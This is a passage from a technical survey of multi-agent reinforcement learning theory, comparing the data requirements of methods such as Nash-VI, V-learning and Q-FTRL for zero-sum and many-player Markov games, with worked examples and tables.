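| Discounted, general-sum | CCE with rules that change from step to step | Polynomial; a stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard | Common signal and a step counter |
| Discounted, general-sum, agents who learn independently | Approximate CCE in the record of play | Quasi-polynomial | A common draw from the record, to replay it |

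## Learning in two-player zero-sum games

A learner can find a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with polynomial data and computation. The known methods differ mainly in whether their data requirement grows with the product $AB$ or the sum $A+B$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two players' action counts, and in the power of the horizon $H$ in that requirement.

### Estimating the game and solving the estimate

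The most direct approach is the plug-in method, which Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, analysed for discounted games with a simulator. The learner queries every joint action in every state $N$ times and records how often each next state follows. It then treats these frequencies, written $\hat P$, as the true transition probabilities and solves the resulting game. With $H$ steps, it works backwards and builds a table for each state, whose entry for the joint action $(a,b)$ is

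$$r_h(s,a,b) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s').$$

Each table is a one-step zero-sum game, and a linear program finds its equilibrium. The equilibrium value becomes $\hat V_h(s)$, which is used to compute the tables for step $h-1$.

This simulator method needs $\widetilde O(H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2)$ transitions, as stated in the first section. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is $10^8/\varepsilon^2$ transitions for $H=10$, $S=100$ and ten actions per player, and $10^{12}/\varepsilon^2$ with 1,000 actions per player. A sharper analysis would not remove the factor $AB$, because the solver needs accurate transition probabilities for every joint action.

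Learning may need fewer than $AB$ averages per state. As the previous section showed, checking fixed policies takes one average for each player and action, or $A+B$ per state. But the learner does not start with the right policies, so it has to adapt its sampling as they improve.

Whether adapting can help depends on when the learner sees the rewards. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the learner sees them only after sampling, every method needs on the order of $AB$ samples per state, because the rewards could make any joint action decisive. The plug-in method is then optimal up to logarithms. It can also use the same data to solve for $M$ reward functions, which adds only a factor of $\log M$. If the learner knows the rewards from the start, the best known lower bound contains $A+B$ instead of $AB$.

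An accurate estimate of the game's value does not guarantee a good policy. Zhang and colleagues' bound for an arbitrary solver is larger for policies than for values by two factors of the effective horizon, or 100 times at $\gamma = 0.9$. They remove the extra factors with a solver whose policies change only gradually as the estimated values change, such as one that adds a small entropy penalty to each one-step game.

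### Nash-VI step by step

Without a simulator, the learner has to play its way to the states that it wants to learn about. Optimistic Nash Value Iteration, or Nash-VI, which Liu and colleagues introduced, does this by self-play, with one program controlling both players. For every step, state and joint action it stores an upper estimate $\overline Q$ and a lower estimate $\underline Q$ of player 1's total future reward. These start at $H$ and 0. Before each episode, the program works backwards from the last step:

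1. For each joint action that it has tried $t>0$ times in state $s$ at step $h$, it computes two bonuses:
$$\beta = c\Big(\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2\iota/t} + H^2S\iota/t\Big), \qquad \gamma = \frac{c}{H}\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\big[\overline V_{h+1}(s') - \underline V_{h+1}(s')\big].$$
Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of the next state's value, $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor and $c$ is a constant.
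2. It updates the estimates, keeping them between 0 and $H$:
$$\overline Q_h = \min\{r_h + \hat P_h\overline V_{h+1} + \gamma + \beta,\; H\}, \qquad \underline Q_h = \max\{r_h + \hat P_h\underline V_{h+1} - \gamma - \beta,\; 0\}.$$
3. In each state, it finds a CCE $\pi_h(\cdot,\cdot\mid s)$ of the one-step game in which player 1 maximises $\overline Q_h$ and player 2 minimises $\underline Q_h$.
4. It sets $\overline V_h(s)$ and $\underline V_h(s)$ to the averages of $\overline Q_h$ and $\underline Q_h$ under $\pi_h$.

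At step 1 of the game, the program stores the current policy if $\overline V_1(s_1) - \underline V_1(s_1)$ is smaller than any earlier difference. Both players then play the current policy for one episode, and the program updates its counts and frequencies. At the end, it outputs the marginals of the stored policy, a pair of Markov policies.

The bonus $\beta$ covers the random error in $\hat P$. Its main term shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, as the error of an average does. But $\overline V_{h+1}$ depends on the same data as $\hat P$, so the usual error bound for an average does not apply. Earlier work used a bound that holds for every possible value function at once, which made the bonus larger by a factor of about $\sqrt S$ and increased the amount of data needed by a factor of $S$.

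Nash-VI instead splits the next state's value into a fixed part and a remainder $\Delta$ that is no larger than $\overline V - \underline V$. The usual bound applies to the fixed part. For the remainder, the error in the estimated probability of state $s'$ is about $\sqrt{P(s')/t}$, and an elementary inequality gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{P(s')}{t}}\,\Delta(s') \;\le\; \frac{P(s')\Delta(s')}{H} + \frac{H\Delta(s')}{t}.$$

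Summed over next states, the first term has the form of $\gamma$, and the second is at most $H^2S/t$, which is the small extra term in $\beta$. The bonus $\gamma$ makes the difference between the upper and lower values grow by a factor of at most $1+2c/H$ at each step, and so by at most a constant factor of $e^{2c}$ over $H$ steps.

VI-ULCB (Bai and Jin, 2020), the predecessor of Nash-VI, also kept upper and lower estimates, but it solved for a Nash equilibrium in each state. This subproblem is PPAD-hard because player 1's payoffs are the upper estimates and player 2's are the negatives of the lower ones, so the payoffs do not sum to zero. Nash-VI instead finds a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in each state by linear programming. The players need a common signal during training, but they can discard it afterwards because the game itself is zero-sum.

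### A certificate on the duality gap

The number that Nash-VI uses to choose its output, $\overline V_1(s_1) - \underline V_1(s_1)$, is also an upper bound on the duality gap of that output. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the two players' marginal policies. The proof shows that $\overline V_h(s)$ is at least the best-response value $V_h^{\dagger,\nu}(s)$ in every state, working backwards. After the last step both are zero. Suppose that the claim holds at step $h+1$. With high probability the bonuses are large enough that $\overline Q_h(s,a,b)$ is at least what player 1 would earn from the joint action $(a,b)$ followed by best-response play. Then

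$$V_h^{\dagger,\nu}(s) \;\le\; \max_{a'}\,\mathbb E_{b\sim\nu_h(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\overline Q_h(s,a',b)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb E_{(a,b)\sim\pi_h(\cdot,\cdot\mid s)}\big[\overline Q_h(s,a,b)\big] = \overline V_h(s).$$

The second inequality is the CCE condition, since a player who ignores the signal and commits to $a'$ faces only the other player's marginal. The same argument for player 2 gives $\underline V_h(s) \le V_h^{\mu,\dagger}(s)$, and therefore

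$$V_1^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1) - V_1^{\mu,\dagger}(s_1) \;\le\; \overline V_1(s_1) - \underline V_1(s_1).$$

The program has already computed the right side from its own data, so a trainer can stop as soon as this value falls below $\varepsilon$, without knowing the true model or training a separate best response.

For example, in one state each player picks heads or tails. Player 1's future reward is 1.5 if their choices match and 0.5 if they don't. The program has often tried every joint action except the one where player 1 picks tails and player 2 picks heads.

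| Player 1, player 2 | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Heads, tails | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Tails, heads | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Tails, tails | 1.4 | 1.6 |

This game is small enough that we can find a Nash equilibrium of the estimates by hand, and that equilibrium is also a CCE. Player 1 plays heads with probability 6/11 and player 2 with probability 5/9. The upper value is 1.156 and the lower value is 0.855, so the certificate is 0.301. The true duality gap is 0.101, because player 1 could earn 1.056 by best responding, and player 2 could hold player 1 to 0.955 by best responding.

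The certificate in this state is the average width of the intervals, weighted by how often the policy plays each joint action. Three intervals have width 0.2, and the fourth has width 0.6 and comes up about a quarter of the time, which gives 0.301. This averaging also makes the method explore, because a large certificate means that the current policy often plays joint actions with wide intervals, and playing it produces more data on those actions.

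The certificate covers only the starting state $s_1$. The logarithm $\iota$ contains the total number of steps played, so the trainer must fix a maximum number of episodes beforehand. The theorem shows that some constant $c$ works but doesn't give its value. If the trainer sets $c$ too small, the true gap may be larger than the number the program prints.

### How much play the online methods need

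Liu and colleagues proved that Nash-VI finds a pair of policies with duality gap at most $\varepsilon$ in $\widetilde O(H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes when $\varepsilon$ is small. The best lower bound is on the order of $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and it comes from single-agent learning. If player 2's actions change nothing, the game is an MDP with $A$ actions, which takes on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to learn. Swapping the players gives $H^3SB/\varepsilon^2$, and the larger of these two bounds is at least half their sum.

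The table compares these with V-learning, in which each player learns only from its own actions and rewards, and with V-learning's 2020 predecessor. The last two columns use $H=10$, $S=100$ and $\varepsilon=1$, and omit constants, logarithms and lower-order terms.

| Method | Episodes | $A=B=10$ | $A=B=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB (2020) | $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{14}$ |
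| Nash V-learning (2020) | $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $2\times10^9$ | $2\times10^{11}$ |
| Nash-VI (2021) | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^7$ | $10^{11}$ |
| V-learning (2021) | $H^5S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $2\times10^8$ | $2\times10^{10}$ |
| Lower bound | $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $2\times10^6$ | $2\times10^8$ |

Nash-VI has the smaller bound when players have few actions, and V-learning has the smaller bound when they have many. The bounds are equal when $AB/(A+B) = H^2$. If both players have the same number of actions, this happens at $A = 2H^2$, or 200 actions each in this example.

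Lower-order terms can change the comparison. Nash-VI's full bound has a second term, $H^3S^2AB/\varepsilon$, which is $10^9/\varepsilon$ when each player has ten actions. At $\varepsilon=1$ this is a hundred times the figure in the table, and the leading term is larger only when $\varepsilon < 0.01$. Taking V-learning's bound as stated, Nash-VI's full bound is smaller only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.19, or 2% of the largest possible value. These are upper bounds for the worst game of each size, so they do not show which method would learn faster in a particular game.

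Two other differences may matter more than the rate. Nash-VI's guarantee also limits the sum of the duality gaps over all training episodes, whereas Nash V-learning may explore with arbitrarily poor policies, which is a problem if the training games have real consequences. But Nash-VI has to solve a linear program for every state and step in each episode.

Liu and colleagues give a variant called VI-Zero for trainers who expect to change the rewards. It explores with all rewards set to zero, guided only by the bonuses, and computes equilibria afterwards. It handles $N$ reward functions in $\widetilde O(H^4SAB\log N/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes. Ignoring constants, at $H=10$ this is fewer episodes than $N$ separate runs of Nash-VI once $N$ reaches a few dozen. Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $H^2SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for learners that explore without rewards, so the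 factor $AB$ is unavoidable.

### Methods that use less memory

Nash-VI stores an estimated probability for every possible transition, about $S^2ABH$ numbers in total. Model-free methods avoid this by updating $Q$ directly from each observed transition. The model-free algorithm in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) needs $\widetilde O(H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes, the same leading term as Nash-VI.

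*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ME-Nash-QL, which reaches that rate while storing about $SABH$ numbers, the size of the table of $Q$ values. In the example with ten actions each, that is $10^5$ numbers, compared with $10^7$ for Nash-VI. V-learning's storage keeps growing with the number of transitions because it needs its learning history to play its final policy. ME-Nash-QL outputs one Markov policy for each player.

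The algorithm's main technique is to split the next state's value into a reference value and a remainder. The reference changes rarely, so the algorithm can average it over a long record of visits. The remainder changes often but is small, so even a rough estimate of it adds little error. The algorithm stops updating the reference early, which reduces the data it needs before the guarantee takes effect.

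ME-Nash-QL still needs about $SABH^{10}$ transitions before it reaches its rate, which is $10^{14}$ in the example, while Nash-VI needs about $S^3ABH^4$, or $10^{12}$. ME-Nash-QL has the lower threshold only if $S$ exceeds $H^3$. Li, Jiao and colleagues give Go, with $2^{361}$ states, as an example, but no computer could store a table of that size. For the 2023 algorithm they list a threshold of $S^6A^4B^4H^{28}$ transitions, which is $10^{48}$ here, so its rate is irrelevant in practice for a game of this size.

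### Reaching the lower bound with a simulator

A learner with a simulator can avoid both the factor $AB$ and the extra factors of $H$. Q-FTRL, the method of Li and colleagues whose bound appears in the first section, works backward from the last step of the game and runs $K$ rounds of sampling at each step. In each round, for every state and each of player 1's $A$ actions, it draws player 2's action from player 2's current policy and calls the simulator once. It then does the same for each of player 2's $B$ actions, drawing player 1's action from player 1's current policy. A round takes $S(A+B)$ calls, instead of the $SAB$ needed to sample every joint action in every state.

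Each player keeps a running average $Q(s,a)$ of what each of its actions has earned, and chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\eta\,Q(s,a))$. Better actions gradually gain probability, but no action disappears at once. This rule is a form of "follow the regularised leader", which gives the method its name. As with other no-regret learning, the record of play ends up close to a CCE, so in a zero-sum game the players can use their average policies independently.

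About $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds per step are enough for Q-FTRL, or $\widetilde O(H^4S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2)$ transitions in total. In the running example, this is $2\times10^7/\varepsilon^2$ when each player has ten actions and $2\times10^9/\varepsilon^2$ when each has 1,000. The corresponding totals for the plug-in method are $10^8/\varepsilon^2$ and $10^{12}/\varepsilon^2$. The lower bound for learning with a simulator matches Q-FTRL's total up to a constant and logarithmic factors, so Q-FTRL is optimal for two-player zero-sum games up to those factors. Its guarantee holds for every $\varepsilon$ up to $H$, with no minimum amount of data.

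With a simulator, the program can learn the steps in backward order, finishing step $h+1$ before it starts on step $h$. An online learner cannot do this because it has to play the earlier steps to reach the later ones. It therefore learns all the steps together while the later values keep changing.

No online method is known to match the lower bound in every factor. Nash-VI matches it in $H$, $S$ and $\varepsilon$ but exceeds it by a factor of $AB/(A+B)$. V-learning matches it in the action counts but exceeds it by a factor of $H^2$. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues described the right dependence on $H$ as unknown. The lower bound comes from games with one active player, and learning against a second player may be harder.

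### When the learner controls only one player

All the methods so far assume that one procedure trains both players. If the opponent belongs to someone else, the learner cannot make it explore or settle on an equilibrium, and the duality gap partly depends on a policy outside the learner's control. Researchers instead measure regret, the total amount by which the learner's rewards fall short of a benchmark over $K$ episodes. Let $\mu^k$ and $\nu^k$ be the learner's and the opponent's policies in episode $k$. The Nash-value regret uses the value of the game as the benchmark:

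$$\mathrm{NR}_K = \sum_{k=1}^K\big[V_1^\star(s_1) - V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_1)\big].$$

If the opponent best-responds in every episode, each term of the regret is the exploitability of the learner's policy. Against any other opponent, the regret can be small even when the policy is poor. For example, if both players always choose rock in rock-paper-scissors, the learner earns 0, the value of the game, so its regret is zero. But an opponent could win every round by switching to paper.

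*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies posterior sampling, a simple algorithm, for a learner that can observe the opponent's actions. The learner starts with a prior distribution over possible games and updates it with the observed transitions and rewards. Before each episode, it draws one game at random from the updated distribution, computes an equilibrium of that game, and plays its own policy from that equilibrium. While data are scarce, the sampled games vary a lot, so the learner tries many policies. As data accumulate, the sampled games approach the true game.

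The expected Nash-value regret is at most $37HS\sqrt{ABHK\log(SABHK)}$, whatever learning algorithm the opponent uses. The expectation is over the prior as well as the play, so the bound holds on average over games, not necessarily for each one. If both players use the algorithm, the bound holds for the absolute value of the expected regret. Even then, it does not bound the duality gap, because the two players' mistakes can cancel, as in the example with rock.

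This bound states its constant, which is rare. In the running example with ten actions per player, reaching an average regret of 1 per episode takes about $6\times10^{13}$ episodes, compared with $10^9$ if we leave out the constant and the logarithm, as the usual notation does. Yueh and colleagues also tested the algorithm in a predator-prey game on a grid, where its regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes and compared well with that of fictitious play, an older method.

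**Unobserved actions.** Sometimes the learner observes only the state, its own action and its own reward. For instance, a radio transmitter may not be able to tell which channels other transmitters have chosen. The learner then cannot estimate the game, because it cannot tell which joint action produced a transition. Work on these "uninformed" games has considered three benchmarks, which differ in how strong an opponent they assume.

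Suppose that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock in half of the episodes and paper in the other half. External regret compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight, which is paper and earns 0.5 per episode on average. Nash-value regret compares the learner with the value of the game, which is 0. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark between these two, the empirical Nash value. It is the value of a game in which the opponent may use only the action distributions that it used in each state. Here the opponent may play only rock and paper, so the learner can guarantee 1/3 by playing paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. If the opponent never changes its policy, this benchmark equals the value of the best response, and the regret is the same as external regret.

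Tian and colleagues proved in 2021 that external regret in uninformed games is at least on the order of $\min\{\sqrt{2^HK}, K\}$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $K$ is the number of episodes. With 40 steps, it can therefore stay proportional to $K$ for the first $2^{40}$ episodes, about a trillion. For Nash-value regret, they showed that a version of V-learning achieves $\widetilde O(K^{2/3})$. In February 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues obtained a regret of order $\sqrt K$ against opponents that rarely change their policies, and $K^{2/3}$ in the worst case. Halving the average regret takes four times as many episodes when regret grows as $\sqrt K$, and eight times as many when it grows as $K^{2/3}$.

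The same four researchers closed the gap in November with *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The paper first explains why V-learning's regret stays at order $K^{2/3}$. In V-learning, each state has its own learner, which passes an estimate of the future loss back to the previous step. For example, in a two-step game played for a million episodes, the second state might give a loss of 0 in the first 990,000 episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average of that loss never rises above 0.01, so over those last 10,000 episodes the first step's learner receives estimates that add up to less than 100, while the actual loss is 10,000. Forgetting old data faster shortens the delay but leaves fewer observations to average, so the estimates become noisier. With a memory of $W$ episodes, the delay adds about $W$ to the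 regret and the noise adds about $K/\sqrt W$. The best choice is $W = K^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $K^{2/3}$.

Their new algorithm, developed with help from OpenAI's GPT-6, replaces the separate estimates with complete candidate tables. Each table predicts the remaining loss in every state and has its own action probabilities. After an episode, the algorithm checks whether each table's prediction in one state agrees with the observed loss plus the same table's prediction for the next state, and it lowers the weight of tables that predicted too little. In each state it plays a mixture of the tables' policies, chosen to limit the mismatch between predicted and actual loss for every way the opponent could influence the transitions.

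The empirical Nash-value regret is $\widetilde O(H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK})$ with high probability, where $S$ counts the states across all steps ($HS$ in the notation of the other bounds). The bound does not depend on the opponent's number of actions, so it also covers a learner facing several other agents, who can be treated as a single opponent choosing all their actions. It holds even if the opponent chooses its policy after observing the learner's policy for that episode. If the opponent then best-responds in every episode, the bound limits the average exploitability of the learner's policies.

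The bound's dependence on $K$ and $A$ is optimal, but the bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$, where $S$ again counts all states. Appel and Kosoy had already reached $\sqrt K$ regret in 2025, but against a weaker benchmark, in which the opponent replies after observing the learner's action. In rock-paper-scissors that benchmark is −1 per round, which every policy meets.

The November algorithm is far too slow to run because the number of candidate tables can reach $(HK+1)^S$, or about $10^{70}$ for ten states, ten steps and a million episodes. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve $\sqrt K$ regret against every opponent remains open.

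## Learning with many players

Ten agents with ten actions each have $10^{10}$ joint actions in every state, but only 100 individual actions in total. A method that must learn about each joint action separately quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, even if each agent has few actions. Researchers call this growth with $\prod_i A_i$ the curse of multi-agency.

The many-player version of Nash-VI, for example, needs $\widetilde O(H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes. With the previous section's $H=10$, $S=100$ and $\varepsilon=1$, that is $10^{18}$ episodes for these ten agents, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each additional agent multiplies the number by ten.

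In the worst case, the data needed to learn Nash equilibria in games with arbitrary rewards grows exponentially with the number of players, but this is not true for CEs and CCEs. In October 2021, Jin and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Mao and Başar independently published methods whose data requirement depends on the largest individual action count, $\max_i A_i$, instead of the product of all the players' action counts. All three extend V-learning, which Bai, Jin and Yu had introduced a year earlier for two-player zero-sum games.

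### V-learning step by step

Nash-VI stores a value for every joint action in every state. In V-learning, each agent instead stores one value per state and step, $V_h(s)$, which estimates its own future reward and starts at the maximum possible, $H+1-h$. For each state and step, the agent also stores a visit count and a probability distribution $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$ over its own actions, which starts uniform.

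The agent has no values for individual actions, so it improves its choices with an adversarial bandit algorithm. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an action and observes only that action's loss. In the adversarial version, the losses may change in any way from round to round, which suits this setting because the other agents keep changing their policies. Each agent runs a separate bandit algorithm for every state and step, or 1,000 algorithms in the example.

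When an agent reaches state $s$ at step $h$ for the $t$-th time, it does the following:

1. It draws an action from $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$, receives a reward $r$ and observes the next state $s'$.
2. It updates its estimate,
$$\widetilde V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,\widetilde V_h(s) + \alpha_t\big(r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t},$$
and sets $V_h(s)$ to the smaller of $\widetilde V_h(s)$ and $H+1-h$.
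3. It passes the loss $(H - r - V_{h+1}(s'))/H$ to the bandit algorithm for this state and step, which returns a new $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$.

The agent does not need to know what the others did or earned. The bandit algorithm can be a version of follow the regularised leader, the rule behind Q-FTRL. To estimate an action's loss, it adds a small constant to the probability of choosing that action and divides the observed loss by the sum. It then shifts probability towards actions with low estimated losses.

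The weight $\alpha_t$ favours recent visits because early visits relied on poor estimates of $V_{h+1}$. With $H=10$ and 1,000 visits, the latest visit has a weight of about 1.1%, and the first 500 visits together have about 0.05%. With $\alpha_t = 1/t$, the estimate would be a plain average over all visits. The total weight that one visit receives at all later times is $1+1/H$, so an error in the values at one step grows by at most this factor when it passes to the step before, and by at most a factor of $e$ over the whole episode. Under a plain average, the total would grow without limit, like the logarithm of the number of visits. Favouring recent visits makes the estimate noisier, because it effectively averages only about $t/H$ visits, and this adds a factor of $H$ to the data requirement.

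The bonus is $\beta_t = c\sqrt{H^3A_i\iota/t}$ for agent $i$, where $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor and $c$ a constant. It keeps the estimates high for rarely visited states, which leads the agent to explore them.

### From regret to each agent's gain

The guarantee rests on regret, measured here against the best fixed action. In a one-step game, regret and deviation gain are almost the same thing. Suppose the agents play the product policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^T$ in $T$ rounds, and the final joint policy draws one round at random and plays that round's policy. Agent $i$'s gain from deviating is then

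$$g_i = \max_{a}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big[u_i(a,\pi^t_{-i}) - u_i(\pi^t)\big],$$

which is its regret divided by $T$. Each agent's gain therefore depends only on its own regret, however the other agents chose their policies. If regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the gap of the joint policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. As *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) describes, researchers have also extended faster rates, close to $1/T$, from one-step to Markov games. Those rates count rounds of updating, not episodes of data.

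An agent in a Markov game cannot apply the same argument by treating each complete policy as one action. Its regret against arbitrary opponents can grow exponentially with the horizon, as in the uninformed games of the previous section. V-learning instead requires low regret only within each state, and it counts the estimated value of the next state as part of the payoff.

Suppose agent $i$ has visited state $s$ at step $h$ on $t$ occasions, and let $w_1,\dots,w_t$ be the weights of these visits in $\widetilde V_h(s)$. Write $q^{(n)}(a)$ for the expected reward plus estimated next value that action $a$ would have given agent $i$ on visit $n$, against the policies the others were using at the time. The bandit algorithm guarantees, with high probability, that the weighted regret is small:

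$$\max_a \sum_{n=1}^t w_n\, q^{(n)}(a) \;-\; \sum_{n=1}^t w_n\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_i^{(n)}}\big[q^{(n)}(a)\big] \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{H^3A_i\,\iota}{t}}.$$

Jin and colleagues turn this into a bound on the agent's deviation gain by working backwards from the last step:

1. Apart from sampling noise, $\widetilde V_h(s)$ is the second sum plus the weighted bonuses. The bonuses are large enough to cover both the noise and the regret, so $\widetilde V_h(s)$ is at least the first term, which is what the best fixed action would have earned.
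2. The estimates for step $h+1$ are already at least as large as the best-response values there. It follows that $V_h(s)$ is at least the value of a best response to a replay of the $t$ visits, in which the other agents draw visit $n$ with probability $w_n$ and repeat what they did then. A deviating agent does not know which visit the others have drawn. The bound allows for an agent that finds out after its move, which can only do better.
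3. If we subtract the bonuses instead of adding them, the same recursion gives a lower estimate, which is at most the agent's value when everyone follows the replay.

The gain is therefore at most the difference between the upper and lower estimates, which consists of accumulated bonuses. At one step, the bonuses over $K$ episodes add up to at most about $\sqrt{H^3A_iSK}$, because the total is largest when the visits are spread evenly over the $S$ states. Multiplying by the $H$ steps and dividing by $K$ gives

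$$g_i \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{H^5SA_i\,\iota}{K}}.$$

Setting the right side to $\varepsilon$ for the agent with the most actions shows that $\widetilde O(H^5S\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes suffice for an $\varepsilon$-CCE. In the ten-agent example, this is $10^8$ episodes, compared with $10^{18}$ for Nash-VI.

The number of agents appears in the bound only inside the logarithm, because all agents learn from the same episodes. The bound also depends on how many actions an agent has, so it is ten times smaller for an agent with two actions than for one with 200.

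V-learning does not use the lower estimates, which appear only in the proof. But an agent could compute them from its own rewards and visit counts. If $c$ is large enough, the agent would then have an upper bound on its own gain without seeing any other agent's data.

### Replaying the learning history

V-learning produces a joint policy that replays action probabilities from training. To play it, the agents draw one training episode $k$ uniformly at random. At each step, they look up all visits to the current state at that step before episode $k$, draw one with the weights $w_n$, and use the action probabilities they had on that visit. They then set $k$ to the episode of that visit.

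All agents must draw the same visits, so they receive a common random seed before play starts. They need no further communication during play because they all see the same states, and they need none during training.

The replay is therefore a CCE but not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. Private seeds are safe in two-player zero-sum games, but in other games they can leave agents with a reason to deviate, as happens to the drivers in the game of chicken when they have no signal.

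The guarantee also assumes that a deviating agent does not exploit the seed. An agent that reads the seed can work out which visits the replay will draw and how the others behaved on those visits, and best-respond. If the agents cannot trust each other, a mediator should draw the visits and tell each agent only which action to take.

Jin and colleagues count $HSK\sum_iA_i$ stored numbers for the replay, which is $10^{13}$ in the example. A table with the probability of every joint action would be just as large for ten agents, but with 20 agents it would need $10^{23}$ numbers and the replay only $2\times10^{13}$. Each episode changes the action probabilities in only one state per step, so an implementation could record only the changes, which would take about $10^{11}$ numbers.

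For two-player zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues also give a version that produces an ordinary Markov policy for each player. It never lets $V_h(s)$ rise, so the estimates move steadily towards the value of the game. It also averages the action probabilities in each state. The proof uses the fact that all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so it does not apply to general-sum games.

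### The extra cost of a correlated equilibrium

In a CE, no agent can gain by deviating after seeing its recommended action, so learning one requires a stronger regret guarantee. Swap regret compares the learner with the best rule for replacing actions, such as "play B whenever you played A, and C whenever you played B". Ordinary regret considers only rules that replace every action with the same one.

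V-learning finds a CE if its bandit algorithms have low swap regret. The known algorithms with this property have an extra factor of $\sqrt{A_i}$ in their regret bound. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of that bound, so V-learning needs $\widetilde O(H^5S\max_iA_i^2/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes for an $\varepsilon$-CE, which is $10^9$ in the example. Song and colleagues' version uses a different bandit algorithm and needs more episodes by another factor of $H$.

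The best known lower bound for both targets is on the order of $H^3S\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For CCEs, V-learning's upper bound is larger by a factor of $H^2$. One factor of $H$ comes from favouring recent visits, and Jin and colleagues expect that a finer regret bound could remove the other.

### Markov policies from online play

A Markov joint policy is easier to store, play and check than a replay. Daskalakis and colleagues gave the first method that learns a Markov CCE from online play without the curse of multi-agency, and it needs only shared randomness between the agents. Its bound is $\widetilde O(H^{11}S^3\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^3)$ episodes. In the example this is $10^{18}$, the same as for Nash-VI, so the bound is smaller than Nash-VI's only with more than ten agents.

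Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, reduced this with policy replay. The agents keep a collection of Markov policies from earlier iterations. In each new iteration, they work backwards from the last step. To learn about step $h$, they play randomly chosen old policies up to that step, then run no-regret learning there with the values for step $h+1$ held fixed. Each iteration produces a complete Markov policy because the later values do not change while the earlier steps learn from them. In V-learning those values do change, which is why it needs its history. If the new policy leads to states that the old ones rarely reached, it joins the collection, and the next iteration collects data there.

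*Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) presents a similar method, developed at the same time, that also finds Markov CEs. The table compares the online methods, with $\varepsilon=1$ in the last column.

| Method | Target | Form of the policy | Episodes | Ten agents, ten actions each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-VI for many players | Nash, CE or CCE | Markov | $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{18}$ |
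| V-learning | CCE | Replay | $H^5S\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^8$ |
| V-learning | CE | Replay | $H^5S\max_iA_i^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^9$ |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | CCE | Markov | $H^{11}S^3\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^3$ | $10^{18}$ |
| Cui and colleagues | CCE | Markov | $H^6S^2\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{11}$ |
| Cui and colleagues | CE | Markov | $H^6S^2\max_iA_i^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{12}$ |

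The upper bound for a Markov policy is thus $HS$ times the upper bound for a replay, or 1,000 times here. Because both are upper bounds, the difference may come from the methods rather than the Markov requirement.

### Games with very many states

All the bounds so far grow with the number of states, so they are useless for a game with billions of states. The usual remedy is function approximation, which describes states and actions by features and learns a function of those features instead of a table. Earlier theory for Markov games used features of the joint action. When those methods are applied to a table, the number of samples they need again grows with $\prod_iA_i$.

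Cui et al. and Wang et al. instead give each agent its own features. For agent $i$, a vector $\phi_i(s,a_i)$ of $d$ numbers describes each pair of a state $s$ and one of the agent's own actions $a_i$. The main assumption is that the agent's expected future reward, averaged over what the others do, is a weighted sum of these features. The weights are unknown and change when the other agents change their policies.

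This last point rules out two standard tools. The first is learning from stored data, because old data reflect how the other agents used to behave. The second is running a separate bandit algorithm in each state, which is impossible when most states never occur twice. Policy replay avoids the first problem by storing the policies instead and using them to collect fresh data in every iteration. Cui and colleagues rely on one trainer controlling all the agents during training. The trainer can estimate the payoffs of all of an agent's actions at once by fixing the other agents' policies and sampling many times. It can then use simpler no-regret algorithms that assume all payoffs are known.

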